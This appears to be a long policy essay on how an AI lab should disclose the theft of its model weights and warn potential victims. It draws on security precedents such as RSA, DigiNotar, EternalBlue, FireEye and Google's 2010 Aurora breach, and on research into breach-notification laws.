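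In late September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord with the White House that Trump called "morally binding". Basu's account of the accord covers outside evaluators and oversight by company boards, but not the reporting of thefts. On 3 December, the companies and the administration set deadlines for four of the accord's goals, including hiring outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Auditors inside a lab might well hear of a theft, so their contracts should specify whom they can tell.

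### When a delay is worth allowing

The argument for delay is strongest when officials can name something specific that an announcement would destroy. An intelligence source may be the only way to learn where a stolen model has gone, and may be impossible to replace once exposed. An arrest or the seizure of a server can also fail if the suspect reads about the theft first. Both reasons can still apply after the intruder has been expelled, unlike the need to keep the intruder unaware while the lab maps its network. Waiting for a patch is a weaker reason, but the delay ends when the patch is ready. If the thief got in through a flaw in a widely used product, a few weeks' silence lets the manufacturer fix it before other hackers start looking for it.

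However, the people asking for secrecy may have their own reasons to want it. A lab about to sell shares would not want to announce that it had lost its main asset, and an agency would not want to explain why it had ignored a warning. The classification order forbids officials from classifying information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to prevent embarrassment to a person, organisation or agency. But embarrassing information can also have a legitimate reason to be classified. If an NSA source reported that a lab had ignored three warnings, an official could classify the report to protect the source, and outsiders could not tell whether the embarrassment had influenced the decision.

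Under the order, anyone with authorised access to information, including people outside the government, can challenge its classification if they believe in good faith that it is wrong, and can appeal to a panel drawn from several departments. A lab's cleared security chief could use this to argue that the lab should be free to tell hospitals what the stolen model can do, but the panel is unlikely to rule in time for the first warning.

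Classification also lasts much longer than a disclosure delay under Item 1.05(c). No information may stay classified indefinitely, but an official who can't choose an earlier date normally sets declassification for ten years away, and can go up to 25. The model would be obsolete long before then. The three delay periods under Item 1.05(c) total 120 days, and the SEC has to agree to any further delay. That is enough time for many patches and some arrests, and a warning about a stolen model could still be useful afterward.

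A lab without SEC disclosure duties can adopt the same limits by agreement. Besides recording its own reasons for staying quiet, it can ask the FBI for a written request that lapses after 30 days unless the FBI renews it with reasons. If the details are classified, someone at the lab with a security clearance can read the full reason while the board sees an unclassified summary. The lab can also ask which facts would be dangerous to disclose. If these are only the date or the thief's identity, it can announce the theft without them.

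When the request lapses, the lab could disclose the theft and the dates of the delay together, as F5 and AT&T did. It could also explain the reason for the delay once that was safe, which neither company did.

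## Warning the people a stolen model could be used against

A lab that keeps a theft from the public for a few weeks can still privately warn the people the thief might attack. F5's customers could have closed off their admin pages two months sooner if someone had advised them to. But most of the people who would have to defend themselves against a stolen model have no contract with the lab, and it isn't obvious that the lab owes them anything.

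### Whether the law requires a warning

The law mostly doesn't require a lab to warn the people a stolen model could be used against. American data-breach laws require companies to notify people whose personal records they have lost, but model weights aren't personal records. Europe's NIS2 directive on network security requires the companies it covers to tell users of their services how to protect themselves against a serious threat, but that duty doesn't extend to a hospital that has never used the lab's model. CIRCIA would only require the lab to report to CISA, which could then warn other targets.

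Courts could create a duty to warn, and California's have come close. In *Tarasoff* (1976), the state's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. Four years later, the same court decided *Thompson v. County of Alameda*, in which the county had released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood, without saying which one. He killed a boy within a day. The court found no duty to warn, because there was no identifiable victim and the judges doubted that a general warning to the neighbourhood would have achieved much. A lab's lawyers would probably rely on *Thompson*. But if the lab learned that a gang was about to use its model against one named hospital, its position would look much more like the therapist's.

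If a US spy agency has credible and specific information that somebody is about to kill, seriously injure or kidnap a person, Intelligence Community Directive 191 (2015) requires it to warn the intended victim or whoever protects them. The agency can waive the duty if a warning would unduly endanger its sources or methods. Information that a criminal group has a dangerous model is probably not specific enough to trigger the directive.

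The moral argument for a warning is simpler. The lab made a dangerous model and failed to secure it, it may be the only party that knows about the theft, and a warning would take a few days of staff time. The judges' doubt in *Thompson* is still reasonable, though, because a warning does little for people who can't act on it.

### What defenders could do differently

Hospitals depend on vendors to write patches for the software they buy, but a warning could persuade them to install those patches sooner. Attackers often compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw that a patch repairs, and a good model makes this faster. Suppose the stolen model can turn a new patch into a working attack in two days, and a hospital usually installs patches after 30 days. The hospital is then exposed for 28 days each time. Installing patches within five days would reduce that to at most three.

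If the stolen model is good at biology, the useful companies to warn are those that make DNA to order. Many of them check each order against lists of dangerous sequences, and a model might help a customer disguise such a sequence. Researchers at Microsoft, led by Bruce Wittmann, used AI tools to redesign known toxins and found that the screening software missed many of the redesigned versions. They told the screening companies privately and helped them fix the software before publishing in *Science* in October 2025. The improved software caught about 97% of the redesigned sequences most likely to work. It helped that there were few companies to tell and few programs to fix. After a theft, DNA makers could also ask new customers for more proof of identity, or have a biologist check borderline orders.

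Banks and utilities would benefit most from knowing what kind of attack to expect. A bank that knows the stolen model imitates voices well can phone customers back before sending a large transfer. A water company can disconnect remote controls it rarely uses.

### Four earlier thefts

Companies and agencies have lost dangerous tools and keys before, and they warned the people at risk in very different ways.

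| Theft | Who heard, and when | Content of the warning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA's login-token secrets, 2011 | Customers and the public, 17 March | Information about the tokens was gone, with no word on exactly what | Hackers used it against Lockheed Martin in May |
| DigiNotar's power to issue certificates, 2011 | Nobody outside, for 41 days | None | Somebody used a forged Google certificate to spy on users in Iran |
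| The NSA's Windows exploit | Microsoft, early in 2017 | The flaw, so that Microsoft could fix it | Patch in March, WannaCry in May |
| FireEye's hacking tools, 2020 | Everyone, 8 December | Over 300 detection rules and a list of flaws to patch | No known attack with the tools |

RSA made SecurID tokens, small devices that show a new login code every minute. A token calculates its codes from the time and a secret number called a seed, so anyone who has the seed can calculate them. In its first letter, RSA said the stolen information didn't allow a direct attack on customers but could weaken their protection as part of a broader attack. Customers couldn't tell from this whether the thieves had the seeds. In late May the defence company Lockheed Martin detected an attack that used the stolen information, and said it had stopped the attack before losing any customer or programme data.

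RSA offered replacement tokens widely only on 6 June, 81 days after the first letter. It explained then that it had already been rushing replacements to defence companies because the thieves had seemed to be after defence secrets. Most customers could have used that information in March, since it would have given a bank less reason to worry and a small defence supplier much more.

DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued certificates, the files a browser uses to check that a website is genuine. On 19 July 2011 it noticed that an intruder had issued certificates in its name. It cancelled the ones it found but missed one for Google, and it told neither the browser makers nor the Dutch government, which relied on its certificates. From early August somebody used the Google certificate to impersonate Google to users at roughly 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all of them in Iran. The breach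 became public only because an Iranian user asked on Google's help forum about an odd browser warning. The browser makers then stopped trusting DigiNotar within days, which they could have done in July if DigiNotar had told them. Keeping quiet didn't save DigiNotar, which was bankrupt by the end of September.

The Washington Post reported that the NSA had used a flaw in Windows file sharing for more than five years when it learned that outsiders had its exploit, EternalBlue. The NSA told Microsoft privately, and Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, a month before the thieves published the exploit. WannaCry, a worm that locked computers for ransom, used the exploit on 12 May and disrupted about a third of the NHS trusts in England.

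The private warning did everything a warning to a manufacturer could do. The hospitals had 59 days to install the patch, and the health service's technology agency had twice told them to install it. Many ran old machines that they couldn't easily update. Britain's National Audit Office later found that the hospitals could have protected themselves without the patch by managing their internet-facing firewalls properly. A warning to hospitals should include steps like that, which don't require money or new equipment.

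**FireEye** broke into its clients' systems to test their security, and a state's hackers stole the tools it used. Its announcement was the most useful of the four because it included detection rules that defenders could load into their systems the same day. It's unclear whether the rules prevented any attacks. None of the tools relied on a secret flaw, and the thieves, very probably Russian intelligence, were already inside many networks through tampered SolarWinds software. They may not have needed FireEye's tools.

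### A stolen model has no patch

In each of those cases there was a specific fix, such as replacing a token or removing one company from a browser's list of trusted certificate issuers. Once browsers removed DigiNotar, they stopped accepting its forged certificates. But patching one flaw found with a stolen model doesn't stop the thief from using the model to find another.

FireEye's detection rules don't carry over to a stolen model either. They worked because a stolen tool contains much the same code each time it runs, whereas a model can write a new program for every attack. A model also has more uses than EternalBlue, which did one job. A model that finds flaws in operating systems can also write ransom notes, and with further training it might do things that the lab never tested.

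The lab still has its own copy of the weights, and probably more chips than the thief. It can run the model on widely used software and report the flaws to the manufacturers before the thief exploits them. Mozilla's 271 fixes to Firefox show that this can work on a large scale. If the thief would eventually find 100 flaws in a hospital system and the lab finds 80 of them first, 20 remain, but customers would receive fixes for the 80 as routine updates, without being told about a theft. The method is of little use against biological misuse, because human bodies can't be patched the way software can.

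For defenders who need an actual message, a useful one would contain:

- **the capability level**, in terms that the recipient can apply, such as "it finds unknown flaws in common medical-imaging software within a day, without expert help"
- **the likely misuse**, which depends on the thief, since a gang will probably want ransoms and a state may want quiet access to power companies
- **signs of use**, such as habits in the code the model writes, which the lab can look for by having its own copy write a hundred attacks
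- **protective steps**, such as taking remote-login pages off the internet, testing backups and installing urgent patches within three days

The signs of use are the least dependable item in the message because a careful thief can edit the code or retrain the model. The message should also state how sure the lab is of each point and when it expects to send an update, since a hospital, for example, cannot keep its technicians on emergency hours indefinitely.

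### Who gets which details

The lab can send different messages to different groups, because a manufacturer needs to know the flaw while a hospital only needs to know what to switch off. It can mark each message with a label from the Traffic Light Protocol. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, maintains this colour code, whose current version has five labels.

| Label | Who may see the message | What a lab might send |
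|---|---|---|
| Red | Only the named recipients | The thief's servers, to the security chiefs of other labs |
| Amber+Strict | People in the receiving organisation who need it | An unpatched flaw, to the company that makes the software |
| Amber | The same people, plus clients who need it | Temporary settings, to an IT supplier that looks after hospitals |
| Green | The recipient's wider community, but not the public | The model's abilities and likely targets, to the health sector |
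| Clear | Anyone | General protective advice |

The labels depend on trust, which wears thin as the list of recipients grows. If each recipient independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking a message in its first week, a message to 20 people has about a 2% chance of getting out. For 1,000 people the chance is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The lab should therefore assume that journalists, and the thief, will read anything it marks green.

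A lab or an agency can warn an industry quickly through an **information sharing and analysis centre** (ISAC), which organisations in one sector use to exchange warnings. A 1998 presidential directive encouraged American industries to set them up, and banks, electricity companies and hospitals all have one. ISACs already have contact lists, so an alert can reach a large part of a sector in an afternoon, though it may not reach a small hospital that hasn't joined.

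AI companies have a narrower arrangement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier AI. The agreement is a good way for a hacked lab to tell other labs which servers the intruder used, but it doesn't reach hospitals or banks.

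The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an ISAC for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security, but set no date for it. The ISAC would pass AI-related warnings to critical infrastructure companies. In July 2026 the White House launched a separate clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, which gathers reports of software flaws from government and industry, ranks them and coordinates the repairs. According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), Gold Eagle can't order a company to fix anything. At the launch, the administration hadn't specified which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data.

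Geller (2026) reported in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts thought the government's promises for Gold Eagle were overblown but that it could help organisations decide what to patch first. Gold Eagle would suit a lab with a list of flaws to hand over, provided the lab first got an answer about data protection, since the list would also be useful to a thief. It seems less suited to warning people that a criminal group has a dangerous model. CISA, which takes part in Gold Eagle, would be the natural sender of that warning, but it had no visible role in the White House's next AI security project, a task force that Geller (2026) described in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*.

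### The unnamed algorithms of December 2026

In December 2026 governments gave a partial warning on a very large scale, though nobody had stolen anything. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said in a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026) on 5 December, that they had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

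The news spread in stages. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. The chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries much of the world's web traffic, said his company had also been briefed. On 2 December the NSA published a notice urging the operators of the most sensitive US networks to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography. These newer methods are designed to withstand future quantum computers, and they rest on different mathematics that doesn't share the weaknesses. Paoletto reported in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, backed the call the same day.

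The notice advised operators to list everywhere they use cryptography, judge which uses are riskiest and replace those first. The NSA added that some devices have cryptography built into hardware that owners may never be able to update, so buyers should insist on the new standards now. Operators could start on all of this without knowing which algorithm was weak.

Organisations had more trouble judging how urgently to act. The NSA described a "significant threat" in its notice, but said the same day, in a joint statement with CISA and the National Cyber Director, that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Both can be true if an attack is possible but very expensive. Britain kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems, while Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. A hospital's technology manager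 who read all of this could reasonably have decided to start that week or to wait until 2029.

The name of the weak algorithm stayed secret for barely a day. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used cryptography software, inferred it from the NSA's advice. The agency had told operators to look for elliptic curves (a family of equations used in encryption) other than two large ones called P-384 and P-521. It did not flag RSA, an older method, and accepted both RSA and P-384 as temporary substitutes. A large quantum computer would break those too, so the advice makes more sense if the danger comes from an attack on smaller curves using ordinary computers. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) concluded that the 256-bit curves protecting much of the web were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought.

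That inference has a weak point, which is that the NSA had preferred P-384 for years, so its list may partly repeat old policy. By 5 December, however, the rumours had become numerical. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, passed on speculation that a new method cuts the security of an N-bit curve from N/2 bits to N/3. One bit less security halves the work of an attack. For a 256-bit curve the figure would fall from 128 bits to about 85, so an attack would take

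2¹²⁸ ÷ 2⁸⁵ = 2⁴³ ≈ 9 trillion

times less work than before. Cook estimated that it would still cost something like $100 million in energy. On the same formula P-384 would offer 128 bits, which fits the NSA's choice of a substitute. But whoever started the rumour could have read the NSA's list too, so this isn't independent confirmation.

If Valsorda is right, the partial warning kept the method of attack secret but revealed the target. A lab that warns of a stolen model should expect its warning to do the same. Once it tells hospitals to unplug a certain kind of scanner, attackers will guess that the scanner has a flaw. They still have to find the flaw, and the lab can delay them by sending the manufacturer the details first and giving the hospitals a longer list of precautions, with the scanner in the middle.

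Who delivered the message also mattered. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that NIST should speak for the government on cryptography because many specialists distrust the NSA, and that officials should brief outside cryptographers and let them talk. NIST (2026) issued a short statement on 3 December urging organisations to speed up their move, but the research it assessed seems to have been a separate result that Anthropic had already published. If a model were stolen, hospitals would probably trust a warning from their own sector's centre more than one from a spy agency.

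Reporting may have hurt the labs. According to Soghoian, Reuters reported on 6 December that the NSA had shut down the labs' AI research on cryptography and proposed rules for future work, including security clearances and a first look at findings. There may be good reasons for these restrictions, but they could still make the next lab slower to report.

### Alarm, and free advertising for the thief

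Warnings frighten people. Constantin (2026) reported in *Prince* that Bitcoin fell to a two-year low as the NSA's advice came out, and Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that security experts had to urge calm. Soghoian worries that frightened organisations will rush their upgrades and break important systems. Some of the reaction was reasonable, since most crypto wallets rely on elliptic curves, but much of the confusion came from what the warning left out. The Bitcoin researcher Justin Drake, quoted by Cook, told people with less than $10 million that they didn't need to do anything and should watch out for scams. A warning about a stolen model could likewise specify who can safely ignore it.

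The lab can also weigh the cost of a warning against its benefit. Suppose a warning makes 2,000 hospitals spend $20,000 each on extra work, or $40 million in total. If a serious attack costs a hospital $10 million, the warning covers its cost by preventing four attacks. A warning based on a weak suspicion, or the fifth such warning in a year, might not prevent that many, because technicians stop responding to alerts after repeated false alarms.

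The objection that a public warning advertises the stolen model applies when the thief wants to sell it. A buyer can't easily tell a frontier model from a cheap imitation with a new name, and a public statement from the lab listing the model's abilities would remove that doubt. The nearest precedent is an auction of stolen NSA tools that the Shadow Brokers, the group that later published EternalBlue, began in August 2016. Outside experts quickly confirmed that the samples were genuine, but the auction drew only about two bitcoins in the following weeks. Weights might sell better, since a buyer could use them for many purposes. A serious buyer could test the model without the lab's statement, so the advertising would mostly attract less expert customers, who are also the most likely to use the model carelessly.

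The lab can avoid most of this by leaving itself out of the early warnings. A hospital can take its login pages off the internet without knowing whose model it is or that a theft took place. An ISAC could report that attackers may soon have an AI model able to find flaws in hospital software, and list the precautions. The lab would still have to name the model, under a red or amber label, to manufacturers and other labs that needed to test against it.

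## Telling the public: Google in 2010 and the evidence since

An industry group can warn hospitals without naming the lab, but that warning doesn't reach voters, investors or most outside experts. The lab eventually has to decide whether to tell the public about the theft. Google faced that choice when it found hackers in its network at the end of 2009, and it announced the break-in on 12 January 2010. Higgins (2010) called this a rare voluntary disclosure of a kind that might never be repeated, since most companies admit to an attack only when the law requires it.

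### Four weeks from detection to announcement

Google detected the intruders in mid-December 2009. The theft had begun with an instant message to an employee in China, according to Markoff's *Cyberattack on Google Said to Hit Password System* (2010). Security researchers later named the whole campaign Operation Aurora.

Google spoke privately to several groups before it spoke to the public. It told more than 30 other companies that the same malware had infected them, according to *Aurora Response Recommendations* by iSEC Partners, a security firm that investigated for several of the victims. It briefed the White House and the State Department. It also contacted at least one person whose email was at risk. In early January, Stanford officials told Tenzin Seldon, a 20-year-old student and Tibetan activist, to call Google because somebody had broken into her Gmail account. She changed her password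 and let Google examine her laptop, Helft and Markoff (2010) reported in *In Rebuke of China, Focus Falls on Cybersecurity*.

David Drummond, Google's chief legal officer, then published the blog post *A new approach to China* (2010). He wrote that an attack "originating from China" had stolen intellectual property and that the attackers had targeted at least 20 other large companies. He said a primary goal was to get into the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. The attackers had reached only two accounts, where they saw subject lines and details such as the date the account was created. Separately, Google had found that outsiders were routinely reading the email of dozens of other activists, probably after stealing their passwords. Drummond advised users to install patches and be careful with links. He also announced that Google would stop censoring its Chinese search results,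 even if that meant closing its Chinese site.

The Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Chinese official calls Chinese Internet open in response to Google* notes that Drummond did not accuse the Chinese government. He said the attack came from China and left readers to infer who was responsible. That was a careful choice, because hackers often route attacks through other countries, and two days later Helft and Markoff still thought it unclear who was responsible. But his wording had little practical effect, since the US Secretary of State, Hillary Clinton, asked the Chinese government for an explanation the day Google announced the attack. A lab that traces a theft to servers in one country should expect the same reaction however it words the announcement.

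A Google spokesman said the company went public partly to alert activists who might be at risk. Google had also been quarrelling with Beijing for years over their censorship arrangement, and the hack gave it an occasion to end that arrangement, a motive few hacked companies would have. The servers controlling the malware had gone offline on 4 January, so the announcement on 12 January was less likely to disrupt an operation that Google was still watching.

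### What Google left out

Google never published a full list of what the intruders had stolen. In April 2010 a person with direct knowledge of the investigation told Markoff that they had taken a password system that controlled access to almost all of Google's web services. Businesses that used Google for their email would have wanted to know this in January, when Google announced the hack.

A more serious omission emerged in 2013, when unnamed US officials told The Washington Post that the intruders had also reached a database of court orders for surveillance of Google's users. The database held years of orders, including classified ones used in foreign intelligence investigations, according to Wired (2013). The intruders apparently wanted to learn which Chinese agents the United States was watching. A former official told the Post that such knowledge lets agents destroy information or "get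 people out of the country" (quoted in Fox Business' *China Hackers Targeted Spy Info in Google Attack*).

This story had been circulating since the day after Google's announcement. SiliconANGLE's *Google vs China Update* (2010) passed on an anonymous source's claim that Google had found the malware in its internal intercept systems just before Christmas. The security writer Bruce Schneier used the claim in an essay, then conceded in *More Details on the Chinese Attack Against Google* (2010) that nobody had confirmed it. Outside experts can do little but guess when details like this are unconfirmed.

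Google could hardly have mentioned the database. Surveillance orders usually forbid a company to reveal them, and officials had classified some of these. Even a vague reference might have confirmed to the intruders that their list was genuine. But without any mention of the database, most readers would have taken Drummond's post as an explanation of the whole attack, even though he called the activists' accounts "a primary goal", which leaves room for others.

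A lab could end up in the same position if it holds court orders for its users' conversations, or results from the government's classified tests of its models. The safest course is to say what it knows the intruder took and not to guess at what the intruder wanted. It could also put the same sentence in every incident notice, saying that the law may prevent it from discussing some matters, so that including it wouldn't reveal whether a particular incident involved any.

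Google's dealings with the FBI also had limits. It reported the breach of the database soon after finding it, according to the Post, but it refused to let an FBI supervisor who worked on Chinese espionage investigate at its headquarters. (The courts later let the NSA refuse to say whether it had any dealings with Google over the attack.)

### What the other victims did

Google's announcement put the other victims on the spot, and most of them stayed quiet.

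| Company | When it spoke | What it told the public |
|---|---|---|
| Adobe | Hours after Google | It had known of an attack since 2 January and had no evidence that sensitive data was lost |
| Rackspace, Juniper, Symantec | Soon afterwards | Attackers had targeted them |
| Intel | February, in its annual report | One sentence about a "recent and sophisticated incident" |
| Yahoo | Never confirmed it at the time | It doesn't generally discuss attacks |
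| Northrop Grumman, Dow Chemical | Did not confirm it | Northrop declined to comment and Dow didn't reply |

Adobe's statement was the most useful of these, though it was very short. According to Dark Reading's *Other Targets In Google Cyber Attack Surface*, Adobe said it had decided to come forward on its own. That may be true, but it had known for ten days and spoke only after Google had made the attacks news. Adobe wrote that it had no evidence of a loss "at this time", according to Threatpost's *Adobe confirms coordinated sophisticated cyber attack* (2010), but The Irish Times' *Adobe confirms online attack* (2010) reported that no sensitive information had been stolen. A lab that announces a break-in before it has finished searching its logs should expect newspapers to drop its caveats too.

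Intel disclosed its incident in one sentence, in a list of possible future harms to its business, under the risk of intellectual property theft. It said the incident happened around the same time as Google's but not what, if anything, the intruders took, so investors could learn little more than that an incident had occurred. Intel maintained that the two incidents were unrelated, according to The Hill's *Intel also targeted in January cyberattack* (2010).

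International Business Times' *Yahoo knew of attacks before Google, kept mum* cites a source who said Yahoo already knew about the attack when Google contacted it. Although Yahoo stayed silent publicly, it privately compared notes with Google, a competitor, before Google's announcement. Analysts quoted in the article thought victims feared exposing their weaknesses and upsetting business with China.

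Other companies have told themselves that a theft didn't matter. Dmitri Alperovitch, a founder of the security firm CrowdStrike, described one in *Scores of US firms keep quiet about cyber attacks* (2012). Chinese hackers had stolen a listed defence contractor's intellectual property. The contractor reasoned that its only customer was the US government, which would never buy from China, so investors had lost nothing and didn't need to know. It may have been right about sales, and a lab could argue in the same way that customers wouldn't buy its stolen model from a foreign spy service. But both arguments ignore the people the thief might use the stolen property against.

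### What changed after the announcement

**Other victims found the intruders.** Alex Stamos of iSEC Partners said a few weeks later that the victims numbered "easily over 100", according to Computerwoche's *More than 100 companies targeted by Google hackers*. Security staff from hacked companies had begun comparing notes on informal mailing lists and kept adding to their list of the intruders' control servers. The code had been in use for at least 18 months without the security industry noticing. Google's private calls had reached about 30 companies, so publicity seems to have helped find many more. iSEC Partners cautioned that it was hard to tell how closely the attackers in the later cases were related to those who hacked Google.

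**Microsoft fixed a flaw sooner.** The intruders had exploited a flaw in Internet Explorer that Microsoft had known about since September and planned to fix in its regular February update. Outside researchers at first suspected malicious PDF files, but McAfee, a security company, identified the browser flaw within two days of Google's announcement. Microsoft then released a patch on 21 January, 19 days ahead of the February update. For about a week before the patch, however, the attack code was online for any criminal to copy, and a security company saw limited use of it against ordinary web users.

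**The US government protested, to little visible effect.** In a speech on 21 January, published by the USC US-China Institute, Clinton called on China to conduct a thorough review and be transparent about the results. She also said that countries behind cyber attacks should face consequences. The State Department was still only planning a formal protest, according to RFE/RL. Chinese officials presented the affair as a company refusing to obey Chinese law.

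**Google left part of the Chinese market.** On 22 March it stopped censoring its Chinese search results and redirected users to an uncensored site in Hong Kong, as Google (2010) announced. It kept its research and sales staff in China. By the end of June it was replacing the automatic redirect with a page users had to click through, because it feared losing its Chinese operating licence, according to eWeek's *Google to Cease Google.hk Redirect, Bowing to Pressure in China*.

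**Google rebuilt its security.** Until then, like most companies, it had largely trusted any device inside its own network. The new design, BeyondCorp, checked each user and device instead, wherever they were. *BeyondCorp: A New Approach to Enterprise Security* traces the project to Aurora, and *Going Beyond Zero* (Adkins and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes an effort that took nearly a decade. Google would probably have done this even if it had kept the break-in secret, because the intruders had shown that the old design failed. Other companies gained more from the new design, which Google began publishing in 2014, than from the 2010 blog post.

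**The hackers carried on after they were exposed.** In September 2012, Symantec's *The Elderwood Project* reported that the group behind Aurora had used at least eight previously unknown software flaws in about three years. Such flaws are scarce and expensive, so the group evidently still had funding and was still willing to attack. Symantec linked the attacks by their shared tools and methods, which is imperfect evidence. By 2014 it thought that several groups might be getting their attacks from one supplier, but that would still mean public exposure hadn't stopped the attackers.

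The publicity helped defenders more than it hurt the attackers. Andy Ellis, who was security chief at Akamai, another of the targets, recalled in *9 Years After* (2019) that the affair made organisations face a threat they had only discussed quietly. A security manager who wanted a bigger budget in 2010 could cite the attack on Google.

### What an AI lab can take from Google's example

The order in which Google told people would suit a lab well. Google told other victims, the government and at least one exposed user before it told the public, and it gave each audience different information. The public post contained no server addresses or descriptions of malware, so it gave the attackers little help in hiding from the next search.

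Other parts of the Google case are poor parallels for the theft of an AI model. Seldon could protect herself by changing a password, but a hospital has no such simple defence against a stolen model. Google's search code was of limited use without its index of the web and its data centres, whereas someone with stolen model weights needs only chips and a fairly short program to run them.

A lab can also find the thief's other potential victims more easily than Google could. Aurora's targets included chemical companies, banks and defence contractors, and Google couldn't have known which of them to phone. Only a handful of frontier labs exist, and they already have an agreement for sharing threat information. A few private calls would achieve much of what publicity did in 2010. But those calls wouldn't reach every data-labelling company, cloud provider and recruitment startup with access to a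 lab's systems, and some of those companies might search their logs only after seeing the news.

Labs have less reason than Google did to fear losing business in China, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models there. They may have more reason to fear their investors' reaction, because a lab's valuation depends heavily on having a model that others lack, while a search engine whose code leaked would still have its users and advertisers.

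### Do breach laws reduce the harm?

One company's experience can't show what disclosure usually does. Most larger studies cover thefts of personal records, because in 2003 American states began requiring companies to tell people about them.

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) asked in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* whether the laws worked. States had passed them in different years, which allowed a comparison between states with a law and states that didn't have one yet. The researchers used identity-theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. With invented numbers, the method works like this. Complaints fall from 100 to 90 in a state that passes a law, and from 100 to 96 in states that don't. The estimated effect of the law is

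(90 − 100) − (96 − 100) = −6

The real calculation also adjusted for lasting differences between states and for nationwide changes from year to year. The researchers estimated that the laws cut identity theft from data breaches by 6.1% on average. The effect is modest, and complaints are a rough measure of identity theft. A letter about a breach may prompt people to notice and report a theft they would otherwise have missed, which would make the laws look less effective than they are.

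*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2023) used complaints to the same agency but compared different kinds of law. Laws that only required companies to tell consumers had little effect on reports of identity theft. Laws that also required companies to tell a state regulator cut these reports by about 10%. Laws that made companies announce even low-risk breaches seemed to increase reports by 4%, perhaps because people stop reading the notification letters.

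Kesari's results support telling an official who can act, and they weigh against announcing every minor incident. They don't show that confidential reports work better than public ones, because several states publish the notices their regulators receive.

These findings only partly apply to stolen weights, which can't be cancelled the way someone who gets a breach letter can cancel a card. The laws may also work by pushing companies to protect their data better, which could happen at a lab too, but the evidence for this isn't strong. Murciano-Goroff (2019) looked at the web servers of many thousands of American organisations and found that breach laws led them to run only slightly newer software.

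### What investors learn, and when

*Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared attacks that listed companies disclosed with attacks that they withheld and outsiders later revealed. Share prices fell by about 0.7% after the disclosed attacks, and by about 3.6% in the month when a withheld attack became public.

The researchers think investors reacted five times as strongly to hidden attacks mainly because managers hide the worst ones, rather than because hiding them angers investors. They estimated that managers disclose an attack when investors already think there is about a 40% chance that one has happened. Adobe fits this pattern, since anyone who had read Google's post would have suspected that other big software companies had been attacked too. The study could not include hidden attacks that never became public, and those may be the ones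 managers were most confident of hiding.

A manager deciding whether to stay silent might reason as follows. Suppose announcing a theft would cost 2% of the company's value, and exposure after hiding it would cost 3.6%. Silence then looks cheaper whenever the chance of exposure is below

2 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 56%

If a spy service runs a stolen model in secret, the theft may have almost no chance of being exposed, so the fear that exposure would hurt its share price won't persuade a lab to announce the theft.

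In 2024, the law firm Paul Hastings reviewed roughly the first year of filings under the SEC's four-day disclosure rule. Most disclosures came within eight days of the company discovering the incident, but fewer than one in ten described its material impact. The rule seems to have produced prompt announcements with little information, much like Intel's sentence in 2010.

In *The Unintended Cost of Data Breach Notification Laws*, Obaydin, Xu and Zurbruegg (2024) found that listed companies became more prone to sudden share price crashes after states passed such laws. They took this as a sign that managers who had to reveal breaches were withholding other bad news. The evidence is indirect, because crashes have many causes. But a lab that had to announce thefts of model weights might similarly become less open about something else, such as worrying safety test results.

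Share prices are a poor guide to the harm from a stolen model because they reflect what shareholders expect to lose. If a gang uses the model against hospitals, the hospitals bear most of the cost, and the lab's shares might barely move. An unlisted lab has no daily share price.

### Why the public should hear of a theft

The argument with the best evidence behind it is that **outsiders notice things**. McAfee and the informal mailing lists worked out much of Aurora that no single victim could see. Arnold and Llerena make the same point about OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, where many of the best questions came from academics, competitors, sceptics and OpenAI's own employees. Several of those questions would suit an announcement of stolen weights:

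- when the intruder got in, when the lab noticed and when it stopped the intrusion
- whether earlier incidents should have alerted the lab to the weakness
- how quickly the lab told the people at risk and the police
- what the lab still doesn't know

Once the lab has expelled the intruder, most of the answers are of little use to a thief, but an outside expert could learn a lot from them about how good the lab's security was.

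Some of this work can now be done without publicity. Higgins wrote that hacked companies in 2010 had no common way to share data safely and confidentially. They now have industry centres and a law that protects them when they share, for as long as Congress keeps it in force. But private groups choose their members and are unlikely to invite their sharpest critics.

Publicity may also **push companies to spend on security**, since customers and investors can demand it only if they know about the problem. The evidence from web servers suggests that this effect is weak on average. It could be stronger for an AI lab, because a theft of frontier weights would be front-page news, unlike a letter about a shop's customer records. A lab whose weights were just stolen already knows that its security failed, so the pressure would matter more at other labs, where executives might still believe that it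 couldn't happen to them.

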